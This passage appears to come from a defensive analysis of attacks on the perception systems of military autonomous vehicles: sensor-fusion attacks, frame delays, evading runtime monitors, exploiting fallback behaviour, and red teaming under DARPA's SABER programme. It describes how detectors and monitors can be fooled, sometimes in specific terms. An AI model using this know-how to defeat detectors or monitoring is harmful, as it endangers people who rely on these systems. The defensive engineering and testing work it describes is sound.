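The supply vehicle must stop for a person who is missing from the lidar data, so it needs a second sensor that can trigger a stop on its own. Many systems that combine sensors do not allow this. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, attacking one sensor at a time with eight kinds of image distortion and three kinds of false radar data.

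Strong vertical blur in the camera image cut the mean average precision of each of the two systems that detect objects by 25 per cent. In the radar tests, which had somewhat different starting scores, no attack cut this score by more than 8 per cent, even when 70 per cent of the radar points were missing. In one of the other three systems, which estimate distances, the weakest vertical blur increased the average error to 3.5 times its normal value.

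The 25 per cent figure may understate the damage. The researchers distorted images from only the front camera, one of six on each car in this dataset, and nearly every strong distortion led to about the same score. That would be consistent with the system detecting almost nothing in front of the car while the other cameras work normally.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the systems use them. The object detectors commonly look for objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match one. This filters out false radar points, but it also prevents the system from using radar to detect an object that the camera missed. A small loss in performance under radar attack therefore partly reflects how little the radar contributes.

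The study leaves out attacks on both sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated one by inserting a false car or pedestrian at the same position in the camera image and the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The software accepted the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 per cent). How much the camera contributed to this result is unclear, because the researchers did not test either sensor alone and their detector, PointPillars, was originally a lidar-only design. They also assumed that both false signals arrive in the right place at the right time, which is the hard part of carrying out such an attack outdoors.

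An attacker can avoid the timing problem by using a single physical object. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers used one specially shaped object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Adding sensors makes an attack harder, but no number of sensors guarantees that at least one stays reliable.

A sensible rule for the supply vehicle depends on how serious a mistake would be. The vehicle stops if either sensor detects a person close ahead, and slows down if one sensor detects a person farther away. This rule causes more false stops. If each sensor reports one false person an hour, the vehicle would react to about 1.2 of them on a 36-minute trip, while a rule that requires detections from both sensors would ignore nearly all of them.

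Neither rule helps against planted figures, but an infrared imager could show the operator that a figure is cold. The vehicle should not use this reading to decide by itself to drive on, since a person in thick, wet clothing may be barely warmer than the trees.

### Checks over time

Software can check that detected objects behave consistently from one frame to the next, because a real person does not vanish from an open track or cover 10 metres in a tenth of a second. If a person disappears from the lidar data, the vehicle can keep that person in memory for a few seconds and brake anyway, but this also makes false detections last a few seconds longer.

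Memory does not help if the attack begins before the person comes into view, because the software has no earlier detection of that person. The software can also check for gaps in the lidar data. On a forest track, the lidar should receive reflections from the ground and the trunks in almost every direction, so a sector without any suggests a fault or an attack. An attacker could fill that sector with scattered false points, so the software would also have to check whether the points form a plausible surface.

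Such checks can fail against an attacker who knows about them, as a check on the shape and movement of bounding boxes did in the FlyTrap tests.

The supply vehicle must start to brake within 0.5 seconds after a sensor stops delivering new frames, so timing needs its own check. Much shorter delays can also reduce accuracy. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that an attack called DejaVu cut a fused detector's mean average precision by 88.5 per cent by delaying the lidar by one frame. Delaying the camera by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73 per cent. At a typical ten lidar frames a second, the supply vehicle moves only 28 centimetres per frame, so it would probably lose less accuracy than a car at normal speed. Its designers should still measure the loss, because the 0.5-second limit allows five lost frames.

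### Authenticated messages inside the vehicle

A check on timing works only if the time stamp is genuine. To protect it, the sending program calculates a short code from the message, the time stamp, a running counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ or the counter has not advanced. Together with rules on which program may publish on which channel, this would keep out an extra computer like the one the FFI team connected to its THeMIS.

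Authentication doesn't stop a compromised camera, which still has its key and can put a new time stamp on an old frame. It also doesn't help if the attacker controls the program that combines the sensors' lists. Designers can reduce this second risk by sending the planner the two original lists, each with its own authentication code, alongside the combined one. A small, separate program checks that every person on either original list also appears on the combined list.

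The codes take time to compute, and that time has to fit within the limit for the whole chain from sensor to brake. Managing the keys may be the larger burden. When a technician at the depot replaces a broken camera, the new one needs a key, and if installing it takes an hour, someone will eventually switch the protection off.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor is software that tracks the detector during operation and raises an alarm when the detector's output seems unreliable. Many monitors flag images that differ from the training data. They may raise an alarm for a truck with strange stripes, but they do not check whether the detector's output is wrong.

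Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out in their survey that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe. They recommend judging a monitor by how many of the detector's actual errors it catches. An invented example with 1,000 frames shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
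| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar frame, monitor raises an alarm | 80 | 20 |
| Familiar frame, no alarm | 855 | 45 |

This monitor recognises every unfamiliar frame, so its developer could report a perfect score on that measure. But it catches only 20 of the detector's 65 errors, and 80 of its 100 alarms are for frames that the detector handled correctly. It might also raise alarms all day when it first encounters snow.

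Ferreira and colleagues add that deliberate attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. Small objects are another problem for the scout drone. A truck a kilometre away covers about 40 of the roughly 230,000 pixels in a scaled frame, so a monitor that examines the whole frame will hardly react to the truck's paint. Examining each detected object separately would help with misclassified trucks, but not with trucks the detector has missed, because they have no bounding box to examine.

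A monitor can still be worth having for fog, a dirty lens or a blinded camera, which affect most of the image. Its requirement should state the share of errors it must catch and the number of false alarms it may raise per hour.

### Encrypted models and different models across a fleet

A skilled team must not be able to read a captured drone's weights, thresholds or recordings within 30 days. Encrypting the files only partly meets this requirement, because the drone needs the key to use the weights, and an enemy who captures the drone also gets any key kept in permanent storage.

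One solution is to load the key at the launch site before each flight and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and its battery comes loose, the weights stay encrypted. To erase the model deliberately, the software only needs to delete the key, which is typically 32 bytes, rather than the model file, which is 241 megabytes for the larger detector in the ARMOR tests. The drone can encrypt its video recordings with a key that cannot decrypt them, while the matching decryption key stays at the launch site.

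The design is weakest when a drone lands intact with its power on, because its memory still contains the key and the weights. The design therefore also has to make that memory hard to read. It also reduces availability, because a brief power failure that restarts the computer in flight erases the key and leaves the drone without a detector for the rest of the mission. The same restart would leave the supply vehicle standing in the forest, so there is good reason to store its key permanently in a protected chip.

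Since no protection lasts forever, a force can also give its drones different detectors, so that a copy of one is less useful to an attacker. In the ARMOR tests, a patch computed against YOLOv3 lowered the confidence of a fine-tuned YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.36, but lowered that of a fine-tuned YOLOv11n, a much smaller design, only from 0.66 to 0.55. The smaller detector had lower confidence on cars even without the patch, so mixing detectors would weaken detection on some drones.

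Suppose the unit with thirty scout drones installs detector A on half of them and detector B on the other half. At the loss rates used earlier, the enemy has an 81 per cent chance of obtaining at least one readable drone in four weeks, and about a 32 per cent chance of obtaining both detectors. If a pattern hides a truck from detector A on 80 per cent of passes and from detector B on 30 per cent, and the misses are independent, then a pair of drones with one detector each will miss the truck 24 per cent of the time.

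The advantage of using two detectors disappears if they make the same mistakes, for instance because their developers trained them on the same archive. The developers should therefore measure how often patterns that fool one detector also fool the other. They also have to test, update and retrain each detector separately, which roughly doubles that work.

### What an operator can confirm

The 46-minute limit for the supply vehicle's trip assumes that an operator can clear each planted figure within a minute, which requires a clear picture of the object.

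DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, uses operators in a similar way. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes a trial at Fort Knox in Kentucky in which four driverless ground vehicles searched for targets and the operator received a cropped image of each detection. The vehicles moved, detected and tracked targets autonomously, but a person had to approve any shot, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports.

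A cropped image shows the object in detail and saves radio capacity, but it cuts away the surroundings. The operator may not see that a decoy has no wheel tracks behind it, or that a civilian is beside a truck. A second, wider image would help, though operators will still accept some wrong detections and reject some correct ones.

Confirmation also does not catch missed detections. To let a person look for them, the scout drone could send one complete frame every ten seconds, whether or not it has detected anything. A truck that stays in view for ten seconds would then appear in at least one frame. The drone would send 120 frames during 20 minutes above a road. Reviewing them would take up the operator's time, and the extra transmissions would make the drone easier to locate by radio.

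### How an enemy can use the fallback

Most of these measures indicate that the vehicle's perception may be wrong, because the sensors disagree, a message fails its check or a monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle then has to respond. If it stops every time, an enemy can stop it just by causing doubt, which is usually easier than faking a person convincingly. A lamp, some smoke or a strange object on the track may be enough. A more sensitive monitor makes this attack even easier.

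The effect appears even without an attacker. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car which brakes for every object its sensors pick up is too conservative and loses much of its availability. At Fort Knox, the leading vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill, stopped and waited for orders. An enemy with a good decoy could choose where the vehicle stops.

The possible responses have different costs for the two example vehicles:

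| Response | Supply vehicle | Scout drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Avoids a collision, but the enemy chooses where it stands | If it can hover, it uses up its battery and is easier to hit |
| Slow down | Keeps moving and gains time to look, but a person on foot can catch it | Gets more frames of the same object, but covers less road |
| Return | Gets away from the danger, but the delivery fails | Saves the drone, but ends the observation |
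| Ask a human | Works if the radio works and the operator is free | Helps with a doubtful report, not with a missed truck |

Slowing down suits the supply vehicle better than its present rule of halting for anything on the track. Suppose the enemy places ten figures beside the track, and the vehicle slows to 3 km/h for 50 metres near each one. Those 500 metres take 10 minutes instead of 3, so the trip takes 43 minutes, which is within the 46-minute limit, and the operator does not have to do anything. At 3 km/h the vehicle can stop in about half a metre, even if its software takes half a second to react.

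This does not work when a figure blocks the track. The vehicle then has to stop and request instructions. If jamming prevents a reply, it could reverse to the last open stretch, so that it at least waits somewhere the enemy did not choose. To do so, it needs rear sensors and a clear track behind it.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the ground vehicles in RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, also adjust their speed and path in unusual conditions according to how uncertain the software is. This gradual response is safer than switching only between driving and stopping, though an enemy can still use it to slow a convoy.

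The scout drone can lose most of its observation time if it flies home after an alarm. If it needs 10 minutes to reach the road and 10 to return, it has 20 minutes to observe. If it turns back after 2 of those minutes, it loses 90 per cent of that time, so an enemy who can trigger the alarm can protect every truck on the road without hiding any. The drone should therefore keep flying after most alarms and mark its reports as doubtful. It should return only if it can no longer navigate or its sensors have stopped working.

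### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may stop an existing attack only because nobody designed the attack to defeat it. For example, an assessor who tested ARMOR only with the patch computed against the original detector would have missed the drop to 0.48, which better indicates what a determined enemy with a copy might achieve.

To imitate such an enemy, the testers receive the detector, the monitor and both thresholds. They extend the objective for computed patterns so that it covers the defence as well:

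min over p of E_c [ S( x(p, c) ) + λ M( x(p, c) ) ]

As before, S is the detector's score for the vehicle with pattern p under conditions c, M is the monitor's alarm score, and λ is the weight the testers give to avoiding an alarm. A pattern succeeds only if it keeps both scores below their thresholds. If the testers find no such pattern at any value of λ, the defence has passed a much harder test than most vendors describe in their product brochures.

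The testers should also try several starting patterns and methods, as Wang's team did, since one failure may only show that the attempt was poor. Every test should include a random patch of the same size as a control. It should also include a crew using ordinary nets and paint, because a detector hardened against computed patterns may still miss a truck under branches.

Tests without an opponent cannot replace this. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. It recommends software that searches a simulation for the conditions in which a system fails. Such a search could find the one approach in five from which the painted truck is invisible, at far lower cost than flying every approach. The white paper describes jamming,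 spoofing and sensor denial as next steps for this method.

### What red teams examine

A red team has permission to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that the system's owner can learn from the results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises red teams that test AI for concentrating on flaws in single models and neglecting the systems around them. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the criticism applies at least as well to the testing of drones.

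SABER, a DARPA programme on red teams for military AI, takes the same view. A presentation by its manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points of attack between the scene and the finished model. The right-hand column applies them to the scout drone:

| Point of attack | What a red team could find out |
| --- | --- |
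| Scene, as a source of training data | Whether staged trucks enter the next training set unnoticed |
| Sensors | How long a light source can blind the camera |
| Connection from sensor to data store | Whether someone can alter recordings while the laptop copies them |
| Database | Whether anyone notices changed labels |
| Model | Whether the drone refuses altered weights |
| Data reaching the model in use | How quickly the software notices repeated or late frames |
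| Queries to the model | How much a team can learn by pointing a captured drone at trucks |
| Scene, during operation | How many painted trucks pass unreported |

A team for this needs people who understand radio, computer networks and machine learning, and ideally someone who has hidden vehicles for a living.

### SABER: aims, measurements and results so far

According to DARPA's page on its SABER programme, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain largely unknown. SABER aims to build a model red team to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

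The programme lasts 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones and a final phase to write up the lessons. Each set of exercises includes four experiments. The red team may combine physical changes to the scene, computed attacks, network intrusion and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the targets are models that classify and detect, not language models, and tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs is also in scope.

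In the ground exercise, the red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. An attack that only makes the vehicle cautious counts, even if it doesn't cause a crash or hide anything, so the exercise directly tests the fallback.

Bastian's presentation scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 10 km/h normally and 6 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team later produces the attack in half the time, R rises to 2.4, a 20 per cent improvement, even though the vehicle still averages 6 km/h under attack.

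Rewarding cheap and quick attacks makes sense, since real attackers prefer them. But the score can rise without the attacks becoming more harmful, so any report should give P separately. For the drone exercise, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, this means a more successful attack would lower the red team's score. The planners presumably mean the success rate under attack.

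The goals are improvements of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the first experiment. The plan compares the team with its own earlier performance, so some of the gain could come from practice with the same vehicle rather than from better techniques.

DARPA's programme page reports no results, and the contracts suggest it is too early to expect any. BAE Systems received 3.9 million dollars in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year contract worth 4 million dollars that includes field tests. Until DARPA publishes findings, a designer can adopt SABER's list of attack points and its repeated exercises, but has no SABER figures to use in a threat model.

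### When to reopen the threat model

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the exercises as more than one-off checks. A threat model needs the same treatment, because its assumptions can fail on a particular day. Four kinds of event should reopen it at once:

| Event | Assumption that may no longer hold | First steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vehicle is lost | The enemy has no copy of the detector, the keys or the recordings | Replace the keys, use the scores for an enemy with a copy, and test patterns computed against the lost version |
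| A new enemy pattern appears | Earlier tests covered the enemy's camouflage | Film it from several directions and count the complete passes that miss it |
| The developers retrain the model | Earlier test results apply to the model on board | Repeat the old attacks, adjust the monitor and check the results on civilian vehicles |
| The mission changes | The scene, the share of military vehicles and the operator's workload are the same | Set the impact levels, thresholds and fallback again |

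A unit often cannot tell whether a missing drone burned or landed intact on the enemy's side. It should assume capture until someone recovers the wreck, because waiting for proof would give the enemy's laboratory time to study the drone before the unit responds.

Changes of mission are easy to overlook because the vehicle stays the same. If a commander moves the scout drone from a supply route near the front to a quiet road behind the front, most of the vehicles it reports could be civilian, as in the base-rate example.

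Retraining may become the most frequent of these events. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, RACER's software can adapt a model to new terrain in roughly a day, while earlier ground vehicles often needed weeks. The supply vehicle has to complete 300 approaches to a dummy without a failure, which takes 50 hours, so the tests would take longer than the retraining. A unit in a hurry could begin with 60 approaches, which take 10 hours. By the rule of three, 60 approaches without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. Until the other 240 are complete, the vehicle should drive only with an escort or on a track closed to people.
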